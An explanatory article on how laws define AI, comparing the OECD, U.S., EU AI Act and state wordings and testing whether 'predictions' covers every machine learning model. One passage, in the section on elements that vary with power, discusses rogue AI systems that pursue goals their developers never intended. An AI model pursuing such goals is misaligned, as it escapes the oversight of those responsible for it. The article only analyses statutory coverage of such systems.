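# Whether legal definitions of AI built on prediction cover every machine learning model, and how laws can single out powerful systems

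## Legal definitions of AI and the words they share

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually define it to establish which machines they cover. Many of the definitions now in force are based on a sentence that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Critics object that a straight line fitted to last year's sales figures also makes predictions, so this definition cannot separate the most powerful systems from everyday statistics. Legislators who want to single out powerful systems have instead used tests based on how much computation went into building a model, what it can do, or how large its developer is.

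### What a definition does in a statute

A law on AI usually has one provision that sets its scope, meaning the systems, models or companies to which it applies ("this regulation applies to AI"), and another that defines the terms used in the first ("AI means ..."). *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into four questions: what the law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. A definition of AI answers only the first question, but a company whose product falls outside the definition has no duties under the law for that product.

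A law's definition of AI rarely determines by itself which systems the law regulates. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, defines an AI system very broadly but mainly targets "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), an Aspen Institute handbook for legislative staff, therefore advises readers to treat terms like "high-risk" as part of the definition.

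Disagreement over scope can take up a whole project. New York City set up a task force in 2017 to examine the city's "automated decision systems". One city agency argued that the definition was broad enough that it might include spreadsheet formulas. O'Shaughnessy (2022) recounts in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that by the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to working out which systems should be subject to oversight.

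The exact wording of US federal statutes has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright* that courts should stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency that clarifies a vague definition on its own initiative can no longer count on a court to accept it. Congress can still expressly delegate the question to an agency, so Adams and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that legislators can no longer leave definitions to the agencies.

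### Judging a definition against a purpose

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the purpose does give reason to regulate. Whether a definition is too wide therefore depends on the law's purpose as well as the definition's wording. For example, a definition that covers a bank's formula for scoring loan applicants is over-inclusive in a law against AI-designed bioweapons, but a law against discrimination in lending has reason to cover that formula.

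Schuett puts these two faults at the head of a list of six requirements for a legal definition:

- It must not be over-inclusive. In the EU this follows from the principle of proportionality, under which the Union may do no more than its objectives require.
- It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will not achieve its aim.
- It must be precise enough to show clearly whether a given case falls under it. US courts can strike down a statute so vague that people have to guess at its meaning.
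- People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it, at least in principle.
- It should be practicable, so that someone with the information typically at hand can apply it with little effort.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

Schuett derives the first four requirements from constitutional law and general legal principles, and the last two from good legislative practice. Schuett judges that existing definitions of AI, including the OECD's from 2019, fail the first three requirements and pass only on flexibility. Schuett calls the other two results debatable and grants that the grades are subjective. The pass and the failures are connected, because loose wording outlasts changes in technology only because it covers so much.

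Schuett defines over-inclusiveness relative to a law's objective but grades definitions without reference to any particular law, which also creates some tension in the verdict. The verdict holds if no plausible purpose would require covering everything the definitions include, and Schuett's example of programs that play games supports that. Schuett recommends leaving the term AI out of the scope provision and naming the techniques, uses or capabilities that cause the risk.

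### The OECD wording and its revision

OECD member countries adopted the non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. The 2019 version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It adds that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy.

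*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the list of outputs to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes AI in terms of agents that perceive their surroundings through sensors and act on them through actuators, such as motors. In the OECD's preparatory report, the program passes predictions, recommendations and decisions to the actuators. On a strict reading, a program that only produces a credit score has no actuator, so it is not an AI system by itself. It becomes part of one if the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan counts as the actuator, and the OECD's diagram allows humans in that role.

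Congress copied the 2019 definition almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It is now in the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Congress left out the remark on autonomy and added that AI systems perceive environments, turn the perceptions into models, and use the models to formulate options for information or action. That description also comes from the OECD's preparatory report, with one change. The OECD allowed for models built "manually or automatically", whereas Congress wrote "through analysis in an automated manner". A formula that an expert works out by hand therefore fits the OECD's description better than the federal one. The chapter mostly organises federal research and sets up offices and committees, so a wide definition does little harm there.

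Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or video, arrived later, and O'Shaughnessy pointed out in 2022 that the OECD's list arguably left them out. The OECD's member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023, and the OECD published its reasons for each main change.

The OECD added "content" to the outputs in its definition to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI. It also said that content is technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. By that reasoning, the 2019 wording already covered ChatGPT.

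The wording changed from "human-defined" objectives to "explicit or implicit" ones. A developer may program a goal directly, but a system can also acquire goals from rules or from training. A language model, for example, acquires them by learning to imitate human text and then learning from people's feedback on its answers.

The new definition also changed the verb, from "makes" predictions to "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The OECD explains that a system infers when it computes an output by running an input through one or more models. Its example is an image classifier, which turns pixels into a label through a long series of additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, objects that "infer" suggests thought to most readers, and that rule-based programs do not infer in either the everyday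 or the technical sense. The OECD evidently meant to include at least some of those programs, since it counts rules as well as data among the inputs.

The OECD gave reasons for two other, smaller changes. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too, and it added adaptiveness alongside autonomy because some systems keep changing after release. It did not comment on two further edits. The phrase "outputs such as" turns a closed list into examples, and outputs now need only be able to influence an environment. If these two edits change the definition's scope at all, they widen it.

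None of this drafting was meant to assign legal duties. Sun and colleagues note that the OECD deliberately left liability and responsibility out of its explanatory memorandum (2024), and they see problems when legislators use the same words in binding law.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes most of its definition, in Article 3(1), from the OECD's revised sentence. The EU also influenced the OECD, as the European Commission's 2021 draft had added "content" to the 2019 list of outputs two years before the OECD did. European legislators moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main clause, but a system only "may" exhibit adaptiveness, so one that never changes after release still qualifies. The Commission has since tried to exclude some simple systems through guidelines.

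California's legislature adopted a variant in 2024 and used it again in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. This version doesn't list types of output. It accepts any output that can influence a physical or virtual environment, provided that the system infers from its input how to generate it. Predictions remain in scope because they are outputs, even though the definition no longer names them.

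| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Environments | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, 2019 | human-defined | predictions, recommendations, decisions | real or virtual | varying autonomy |
| U.S. Code, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | human-defined | same three | real or virtual | neither; adds perceiving, modelling and inference |
| OECD, 2023 | explicit or implicit | "such as" predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | physical or virtual | systems vary in both |
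| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | explicit or implicit | "such as" the same four | physical or virtual | varying autonomy; may adapt |
| California, 2024 | explicit or implicit | any; no list | physical or virtual | varying autonomy only |

### How the wording spreads

Adams and colleagues sort almost all legal definitions of AI into four families: the OECD's, a five-part definition from a 2018 US defence act, a family built around "automated decision systems", and a newer one for general-purpose AI. Drafters often copy a definition in full, even when their law has a quite different goal from the law they copy. Six executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump use the federal version of the OECD wording.

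It also keeps appearing in state legislation, in the form that the OECD replaced in 2023. The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026) consists of the federal definition with trivial changes, an instruction on where to codify it, and a start date of July 1, 2026. During the House debate, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Mississippi House adopts definition of AI* (2026), Representative Dan Eubanks asked why the state should define AI if it was not going to regulate the industry. The sponsor, Jill Ford, replied that the definition would be a baseline for future AI legislation. The House passed the bill by 87 votes to 22 on February 4, and the governor approved it on March 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; define* (2026). Because Mississippi has not yet settled on a purpose for the definition, it is neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive by Schuett's standard,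 but it could become either once a later legislature attaches duties to it.

On the same day in February, a Pennsylvania Senate committee amended a bill with the same core wording. The text in EIN Presswire's *Senate Bill 939 Printer's Number 1424* adds that the term includes generative AI, which closes the gap that the OECD had closed with the word "content". The bill would create a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out new products under relaxed rules. A wide definition would therefore let more companies into the programme rather than place more of them under a duty. In June, LegiScan's *Comments* (2026) still showed the February amendment as the latest action.

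Copying of this kind is common in AI legislation. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, compares the texts of 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025. It reports that legislators often take language from other bills or from model bills, which are templates written by advocacy groups or companies, and make small changes that sometimes matter. One civil rights group's model bill, the acknowledged basis for the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, shared substantial language with 11 other bills. The researchers also found an Oklahoma bill that mirrors a template reportedly from the software company Workday. Journalists had already identified six other state bills that did so. These examples concern whole bills, so they don't show how many bills contain the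 OECD's sentence.

### Training, models and systems

The systems these definitions have to sort differ enormously in size, but most now rest on machine learning. A machine learning model is, roughly, a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula fits a set of examples. For example, a shop might estimate a day's ice cream sales $y$ from the temperature $x$ using $y = a + bx$. This model has two parameters, and training it means finding the $a$ and $b$ that minimize the total squared error on past days. In machine learning, an estimate of an unknown value from known ones is usually called a prediction, whether or not it concerns the future. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have billions of parameters, which their developers first adjust to make the model better at predicting the next piece of a text.

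All this adjusting takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Fitting the ice cream line to 1,000 days of sales takes about 6,000 FLOP, while the largest training runs take more than $10^{25}$. The total for a model is its training compute. (FLOP *per second* is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

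A model needs other components before a person can use it. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture (the structure of the formula), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, ChatGPT is a system that contains a language model. Legal texts often fail to separate the two clearly. SB 53, for example, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "system". The distinction can have practical consequences. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures to the system, but the model may well have kept what it had learned from the data.

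Five systems make useful test cases for a definition or a threshold:

1. A shop forecasts next week's sales by averaging the sales of past weeks.
2. A bank scores loan applicants with logistic regression, an old statistical method that turns a weighted sum of facts about a person, such as income and past defaults, into a probability.
3. A large neural network, a model with many layers of simple calculations, forecasts the weather and does nothing else.
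4. A small language model gets much of its ability cheaply, by training on the outputs of a stronger model.
5. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, those able to do a wide range of tasks, which US statutes call foundation models.

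## Whether "predictions" covers every machine learning model

All five of these systems make predictions in the engineers' sense of the word, and critics of the OECD wording start from that fact. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviews one hundred official definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. The word "predictions" or "predict" appears in 31 of them, and Weitzel argues that it takes in any machine learning system, however weak or powerful. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

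1. A trained machine learning model takes inputs and returns estimates.
2. An estimate of an unknown value is a prediction.
3. No other element of the definition varies with a system's power.
4. Therefore the definition covers weak and powerful systems alike and cannot separate them.

The conclusion is right about the OECD wording, including the version in Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, but two of the premises are slightly wrong. Some machine learning models return something other than an estimate, and some elements of the definition vary with a system's power. The argument still holds after both corrections, but they matter to anyone who hopes to fix the definition by changing a word.

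### Two models under Article 3(1)

Suppose an estate agency wants to estimate what a flat would sell for. It has records of 10,000 past sales, with ten facts about each flat, such as its floor area and its distance from the nearest station. The agency fits a linear regression:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{10}x_{10}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the estimated price, the $x$'s are the ten facts, and the eleven $b$'s are the parameters. As with the ice cream line, training minimizes the total squared error, which is called least squares.

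The facts about the flats go into a table $X$ with 10,000 rows and 11 columns, including a column of 1s to go with $b_0$. The best parameters solve the equations $X^{\top}X\,b = X^{\top}y$, where $y$ lists the prices the flats sold for. The table $X^{\top}X$ has 11 rows and 11 columns, but it is symmetric, so only 66 of its entries need computing. Each entry is a sum of 10,000 products and takes about 20,000 operations, or 1.3 million for all 66. The right-hand side adds another 220,000, and solving the eleven equations adds only a thousand or so. The total is about 1.5 million operations, or 2.6 million if the program ignores the symmetry, so 2 million is a fair round number.

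A laptop that performs 100 billion operations a second would finish 2 million operations in 20 millionths of a second. The same laptop would need about 32 million years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, the figure that a 2024 California bill used in its test for the largest models. That is 50 billion billion times as many operations.

Developers train a language model on the same kind of exercise. The model receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next (a token is a word or a piece of one, such as "ing"). The right answer is whatever token comes next in the original text, so nobody has to label the data. Training reduces the average of this penalty over all the text:

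$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The penalty is 1.39 if the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it gave a probability of 0.5. This penalty serves the same purpose as squared error in the regression. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 predictions.

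The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. Both models meet all seven as worded:

| Element of Article 3(1) | Flat-price regression | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| machine-based system | runs on a laptop | runs on a data centre's chips |
| varying levels of autonomy | works out the price once someone types in ten facts | works out the answer once someone types in a question |
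| may exhibit adaptiveness | optional | optional |
| explicit or implicit objectives | smallest total squared error | smallest next-token penalty, then rewards for good answers |
| infers how to generate outputs | derives 11 parameters from past sales | derives billions of parameters from text |
| outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | a price | the next token and, token by token, content |
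| can influence physical or virtual environments | the price appears in an online listing | the text reaches people and other software |

Most of the argument depends on the row on outputs. The European Commission defines a prediction just as engineers do, as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. The regression that estimates the flat's unknown price from the ten known facts fits this definition exactly. The Commission also describes content as technically a sequence of "predictions" or "decisions".

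Once developers have trained a language model further on people's feedback, its probabilities are closer to choices about what to write, and no longer estimate how some existing text would continue. A frontier model's output therefore fits the word "prediction" a little less neatly than an estimate of a flat's price does, but the list, which also includes "decisions", still covers all of it.

The guidelines also support the rows on objectives and inference. The European Commission gives optimising a cost function as an example of an explicit objective, and total squared error is a cost function. Recital 12 of the Act, an explanatory passage in its preamble, describes inference partly as deriving models from data, which least squares does. The Commission accepts that linear regression models have the capacity to infer, but it excludes some systems of this kind.

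### The everyday meaning of "prediction"

A court might not read "prediction" as engineers do. In ordinary English, as Weitzel points out, a prediction is a statement about the future, and judges often give an undefined word in a statute its ordinary meaning. Much of machine learning would then not count as prediction. Many image generators, for example, learn by restoring pictures that developers have degraded until nobody could recognise them. The model estimates the missing pixels, which has nothing to do with the future.

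This reading would make the definition even worse at picking out powerful systems. A shop's sales forecast, a credit scorer's estimate that an applicant will default and a weather forecast would still be covered, because they all concern the future. It would be doubtful whether the two language models make predictions, so they would have to qualify through "content", "recommendations" or "decisions" instead. A lawyer could argue that not every estimate is a prediction, but that would do little to help a client who runs a simple forecasting tool.

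### Elements that vary with power

Article 3(1) requires only "varying levels" of autonomy, which recital 12 explains as "some degree" of independence. The European Commission describes a range from fully manual systems to systems that run with no human involvement, and reads the definition as excluding only those designed to work solely under full manual control. A program that takes typed inputs and produces an output that no human has exactly specified is therefore autonomous enough. More powerful systems do tend to have more autonomy. A frontier model can carry out a long series of steps without help, while the regression returns one number and stops. This additional autonomy may call for stricter human oversight, but it doesn't affect whether a system meets the definition.

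Weitzel illustrates how low this bar is with a picture of a dog. When a user asks a computer to show the picture full screen, the computer sets more than two million pixels without the user specifying any of them. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, distinguishes two meanings that autonomy could have here. One is automation, which ordinary software also has. The other is relying on what the system has learned rather than on rules that people wrote, which comes close to the requirement to infer. The flat-price regression is autonomous in the first sense, and also in the second if fitting parameters counts as learning.

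Adaptiveness is optional, and requiring it wouldn't help. If an agency automatically refits its regression every night, the system arguably adapts after release. GPT-4, as Weitzel notes, does not change its parameters in response to users' feedback. A strict requirement could therefore cover the regression but miss GPT-4.

Weitzel argues, unconvincingly, that the element on objectives excludes rogue AI systems, which pursue goals their developers never intended and may be the most dangerous systems. In Weitzel's view, a rogue system escapes the 2019 wording because it no longer pursues "human-defined" objectives. But that wording covers a system that *can* make predictions for human-defined objectives, and a system doesn't lose that ability when it starts to pursue something else. Weitzel thinks the newer phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" has the same flaw, because an implicit objective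 is one that the explicit objective implies. However, the European Commission counts goals that can be deduced from a system's behaviour as implicit objectives, so a rogue system would have them too.

Inference is the one element that somebody has sorted into grades. Poretschkin proposes five levels, according to how far data shape the formula that turns inputs into outputs:

- At level 0, people fix the formula completely, as in a program that reports averages and counts.
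- At level 1, people choose the form of the formula and data set the numbers in it. Linear and logistic regression belong here.
- At level 2, data also choose between ready-made alternatives, such as which inputs to keep.
- At level 3, data build the structure itself. A decision tree, for example, learns which questions to ask and in what order.
- At level 4, the model also learns its own way of representing the inputs, as deep neural networks do.

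A law that required level 4 would exclude the flat-price regression, but it would still cover a small deep network that a student trains in a minute, along with the weather network and the frontier model. The levels also don't track accuracy very well. Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 records, one largely automatic (level 3) and the other designed by hand around a fitted regression (level 1). Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the automatic scorecard would rank the pair correctly 85.2% of the time and the hand-designed one 85.0%. Two scorecards from one dataset are too little evidence for a general conclusion, but they show that a higher level of inference doesn't necessarily make predictions much better.

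The remaining condition is influence on physical or virtual environments. The European Commission takes this to mean that AI systems actively affect their surroundings, but it counts data flows as virtual environments, and nearly any program changes data flows. Weitzel goes further and says that only a machine that never changed, and so did not work, would fail this condition.

Autonomy varies with power, so the premise that no other element does is false. But no other element sets a minimum that weak systems fail to reach, and the conclusion still follows from this. This suggests raising the minimum as a remedy. Weitzel proposes requiring "substantial" autonomy but concedes that the word is still vague.

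### Models that do not predict

Weitzel's statement that "prediction", in its technical sense, covers all machine learning systems is nearly true, but clustering is an exception. Clustering methods sort data into groups without right answers to learn from. For example, a shop might use the common k-means method to divide its customers into five groups, so that the customers in each group are as similar as possible. The data hold no unknown value for the method to estimate. It is hard to call a customer's group a hidden fact that the method uncovers, because the shop chose the number five, and choosing six would have produced different groups. In the European Commission's example of drug discovery, a system groups chemical compounds and predicts new treatments from their similarities, but the prediction is a further step that uses the groups.

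Programs that learn to play games also fit poorly. In reinforcement learning, a program plays many games, receives a reward for winning, and learns a policy, which is a rule that turns each position into a move. Many such programs also predict their chance of winning, but a policy can work without that prediction, and the move it produces isn't an estimate of anything. Weitzel's argument about recommendations could answer this: proposing an action implies a prediction that the action will serve the goal best. But by that reasoning a thermostat also predicts that turning on the heating is best, and the word "prediction" no longer distinguishes anything. A definition that Sun and colleagues quote avoids the problem by describing a model as a transformation of inputs into outputs. Its examples include selecting a robot's next action as well as predicting the next word.

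"Predictions" also covers many things that most people would not call machine learning. A dashboard that shows a shop's average sales for last month describes the past, but if the shop uses that same average to estimate next week's sales, it has made a prediction without changing the arithmetic. A firm that surveys 1,000 people and reports an average for the whole country is also making a prediction by the European Commission's definition, because it is estimating an unknown value from known ones. Yet the Commission lists software that calculates a population average from a survey as basic data processing.

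Formulas that people write by hand also make predictions. An experienced estate agent may price flats at €4,000 per square metre without fitting anything to data. Whether that formula falls under Article 3(1) depends on the word "infers", because recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people. A regression on floor area that arrived at the same €4,000 would return the same price for every flat, but it would have derived its formula from data. The requirement to infer can therefore separate learned formulas from written ones, but it does not measure power and can exclude very capable programs. The European Commission excludes chess programs that search ahead and score positions by fixed rules, and IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, worked largely in that way.

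The full list of outputs in Article 3(1) covers the cases that "predictions" misses. A move in a game is a decision, and assigning a customer to a group arguably is too. The list is also open, so an output that is none of the four listed types can still count. The whole list therefore covers all machine learning, but saying that "predictions" alone does so is a slight exaggeration.

The list also covers much more than machine learning. In *How VADER is your AI?*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) test definitions of AI against examples they believe a law on AI should leave out. They conclude that a thermostat fits both the 2019 and the 2023 OECD wording, because it is a machine-based system that makes decisions influencing a physical environment. The governor of a steam engine, a mechanical device that closes a valve when the engine runs too fast, also fits. Business dashboards fit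 too, since they can help people decide what to do and so might count as making recommendations. In the EU, recital 12 would probably exclude the governor, but a country that copies only the definition would lack that exclusion.

### Deleting "predictions" from the list

Deleting "predictions" from Article 3(1) would not change what the definition covers, because the listed outputs are only examples and an estimated price would still be an output. Ten of the definitions in Weitzel's survey already accept any type of output, as California's 2024 definition does.

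Deleting "predictions" has more effect when a definition's list of outputs is closed. The economist Avi Goldfarb suggested the deletion to a committee of Canada's House of Commons, which was considering a bill that named all four outputs. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Goldfarb objected that the bill's definition covered any prediction model, including an average or a regression. Goldfarb's replacement covers using machine learning or another AI technique to generate content or make decisions, leaving out predictions and recommendations.

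This does better than the OECD wording on some of the five test systems. It excludes the shop's sales forecast and the weather network, as long as people make the decisions and nobody counts a forecast as content. It covers both language models, since they generate text. Whether it covers the credit scorer depends on how the bank uses the score. If the system gives an employee a probability of default, it only predicts and is out of scope. If the bank adds one line of code that refuses every applicant above 10%, the system makes decisions and is in scope, even though its parameters are the same. The bank could take it out of scope again by asking an employee to click "refuse".

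Goldfarb's wording also doesn't separate weak generators from strong ones. A program can learn from a single novel how often each word follows each other word, then string words together at those rates. This program is a very bad language model, but the wording covers it because it generates content. The weather network falls outside the wording, even though it takes vastly more computation to train.

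Deleting "predictions" from a definition could also remove systems that a law has good reason to cover. Weitzel compares Netflix's suggestions with a system that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend but recommends nothing. The prediction is more dangerous, because a parole board may act on it. Weitzel doesn't propose deleting the word, and finds it useful for narrowing a definition towards what people usually call AI. To pick out the most powerful models, Weitzel would focus on whether a system uses machine learning instead of whether it infers. That would exclude the sundial, one of Weitzel's examples of an accidental AI system, but would still cover the flat-price regression, which also learns from data.

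### Accuracy, generality and harm

"Powerful" can mean accurate at one task, and by that standard a simple model can be powerful. A regression may estimate flat prices in one town better than a frontier model that has never seen the local sales records, and the weather network may forecast rain better than every language model.

Predictive models differ in generality, the range of tasks they can do, depending on what they predict. People can write a huge number of tasks as text to be continued. A question can be followed by its answer, a French sentence by its English translation, and a description of a program by the code. A model that predicts the next token well enough in enough kinds of text can therefore do many of these tasks, whereas the regression can only return a price.

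Power to do harm depends on accuracy and generality, but also on what people do with the output. A credit scorer has no generality at all, and a bank can still use it to refuse thousands of loans unfairly. The five test systems compare as follows:

| System | What it predicts | Range of tasks | One way it could do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop's sales forecast | next week's sales | one | the shop orders too much stock |
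| Credit scorer | whether an applicant will default | one | a bank wrongly refuses loans |
| Weather network | future weather | forecasting weather | people are unprepared for a storm it missed |
| Small language model | the next token | many | a fraudster uses it to write convincing messages |
| Frontier model | the next token | very many | an attacker uses it as an expert assistant |

The two language models differ from the other three systems only in their range of tasks, which Article 3(1) does not mention. Even in that column, the small language model and the frontier model differ only in degree.

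## Attempts to exclude simple models from the definition

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a definition of AI that named statistical methods. The definition in the final AI Act names no methods and relies on the word "infers" instead. The Commission has since issued guidelines that exclude some simple models, even though it says those models infer.

### The list of techniques in the 2021 draft

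The draft defined AI as software that generated outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, and that was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list had three parts: machine learning; "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", such as expert systems, which apply knowledge collected from human experts; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

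Linear regression easily qualified as AI under the European Commission's draft, since it is a statistical approach and least squares is an optimisation method. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that the draft classed almost all existing and future software as AI. This exaggerates, because a program that only plays music files uses none of the techniques the draft listed. But many ordinary programs search or optimise at some point. A route planner, for example, searches for the shortest path and recommends it.

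Critics also worried that the definition might cover too little. In the literature that Poretschkin reviews, Giusella Finocchiaro warned that a list of techniques might leave out future ones, and Joshua Ellul doubted that anyone could update the list fast enough.

In 2022 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed the annex from its version of the law. That version instead mentioned machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in two recitals. Poretschkin notes that it gave logistic regression as an example of machine learning. The final Act dropped that example but does not expressly exclude logistic regression.

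### "Infers" and recital 12

Most of the elements in Article 3(1) also fit ordinary software, so the requirement to infer has to do nearly all of the excluding. Recital 12, which helps courts to interpret the Act but has no binding force of its own, makes four points about it:

- The definition should distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches", and should not cover rules that people alone have defined.
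- Inferring means producing outputs, and also deriving models or algorithms from inputs or data.
- The techniques that make this possible are machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches.
- The capacity to infer goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling.

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) illustrates the main distinction with two programs that decide asylum applications. The one that learned from data how to decide is AI, and the one that applies rules people wrote is not, even if both turn down exactly the same people. A compiler, which translates programmers' code for the machine, is not AI either, however complicated it is.

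The recital is much less clear about expert systems. People supply their rules, which points towards exclusion, but they are the standard example of a knowledge-based approach, which points towards inclusion. Practising lawyers writing on the blog Data Protection Report see a contradiction here that the European Commission's guidelines appear to have "replicated and magnified". In those guidelines, the Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

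The Commission's list of knowledge-based techniques also restores much of the old Annex I, including search and optimisation methods. It omits only statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation.

None of this clearly excludes a regression, which derives its parameters from data. A lawyer could still cite the phrase "simpler traditional software systems", but it doesn't define how simple a system has to be. The Commission tried to clarify this in its guidelines.

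### The Commission's four exclusions

Banks widely use logistic regression to score loan applicants, so they had a strong interest in whether the legal definition of AI covered it. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that banks were trying to have the method excluded, and that the Commission had told member states' representatives that it considered such techniques AI. Two months later, in February 2025, the Commission published guidelines that seem to exclude them. It adopted the final version on 29 July 2025 and kept the sentences that critics had criticized most.

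The European Commission gives a general reason for its exclusions. Some systems can infer, but only "in a narrow manner", because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. It then describes four groups:

- Some systems improve mathematical optimisation, or speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". One example is a model that predicts network traffic so that a satellite operator can share out bandwidth.
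- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling. Databases, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards belong here.
- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb that find a good answer when an exact one would take too long. The example is a chess program that searches ahead without having learned from data.
- Simple prediction systems do no better than a basic statistical rule, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

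The boundaries between these groups and AI are hard to follow. The Commission lists sorting and searching among the operations that knowledge-based AI uses to reason, yet it excludes databases that sort and chess programs that search. Data Protection Report found no obvious logic in the examples and could only guess that the definition excludes "basic" rules and covers complex ones, whether or not people wrote them all.

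Regression causes a more serious problem. The Commission says that the models in the optimisation group have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), points out that this contradicts recital 12, under which the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing. It also contradicts the Commission's own account of basic data processing, which involves no learning or modelling at any stage, because fitting a regression to past sales involves both.

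### Age and performance as tests

The European Commission's guidelines contain two tests that are not in the Act. First, the Commission suggests that a system may be too basic to count as AI if it "has been used in consolidated manner for many years". Under the second test, a system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule" falls outside the definition "due to its performance", even if it technically uses machine learning.

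ICCL calls the reasoning about age bizarre and says that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant. Data Protection Report offers a possible defence, which is that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand. Long experience with a method does reveal how it tends to fail. But a method's age is a poor guide to its simplicity. Decision trees have been in use since the 1980s, but they rank well above regression on Poretschkin's levels of inference. An age test would also narrow the definition over time, since language models will eventually be old too.

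It is also unclear whether the age test applies to old systems or to old methods. A bank that fits a new logistic regression next year will have a new system using an old method. A separate transitional rule in the Act already exempts most high-risk systems on the market before the duties begin, until someone changes them substantially. The age test therefore adds something mainly if it covers new systems that use old methods.

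The performance test is a capability threshold, though a very low one. Let $P_S$ be a system's performance on some task and $P_B$ the best performance that a basic rule achieves on the same task. The system falls outside the definition if

$$P_S \le P_B$$

The Commission doesn't say which rules are basic, how and on what data to measure performance, or by how much a system must beat the rule. All its examples are averages, which suggests that "basic" means little more than taking a mean.

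Suppose a shop predicts its daily ice cream sales by averaging past sales, and the predictions are off by 20 on average. A straight line based on temperature is off by 12, and a badly trained neural network is off by 21. If averaging is the only basic rule, the line counts as AI and the neural network does not. If fitting a line is also a basic rule, neither model counts as AI.

The choice of measure can matter just as much. The two credit scorecards that Poretschkin built rank borrowers almost equally well, so by that measure the simpler one practically achieves the performance of the more automated one. But on average precision, which focuses on finding the roughly 7% of borrowers who defaulted, the automated scorecard scored 0.374 and the simpler one 0.360, a relative difference of nearly 4%. A regulator could reasonably decide either way on whether the simpler method "achieves" the same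 performance.

The test also exempts products that perform poorly. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could argue that its software is not AI because it performs no better than a simple rule. Applicants would need protection from such software at least as much as from software that works.

### The test systems under the exclusions

The exclusions sort the five test systems like this:

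| System | Exclusion that might apply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop's sales forecast | simple prediction systems | out |
| Credit scorer | optimisation and regression methods | disputed |
| Weather network | optimisation methods | probably in |
| Small language model | none | in |
| Frontier model | none | in |

The easiest case among the European Commission's examples of excluded systems is a store that uses an average to predict how many items of a product it will sell each day. A store that used a more elaborate model for the same purpose could still be using an AI system, because the exclusion depends on the method and its performance.

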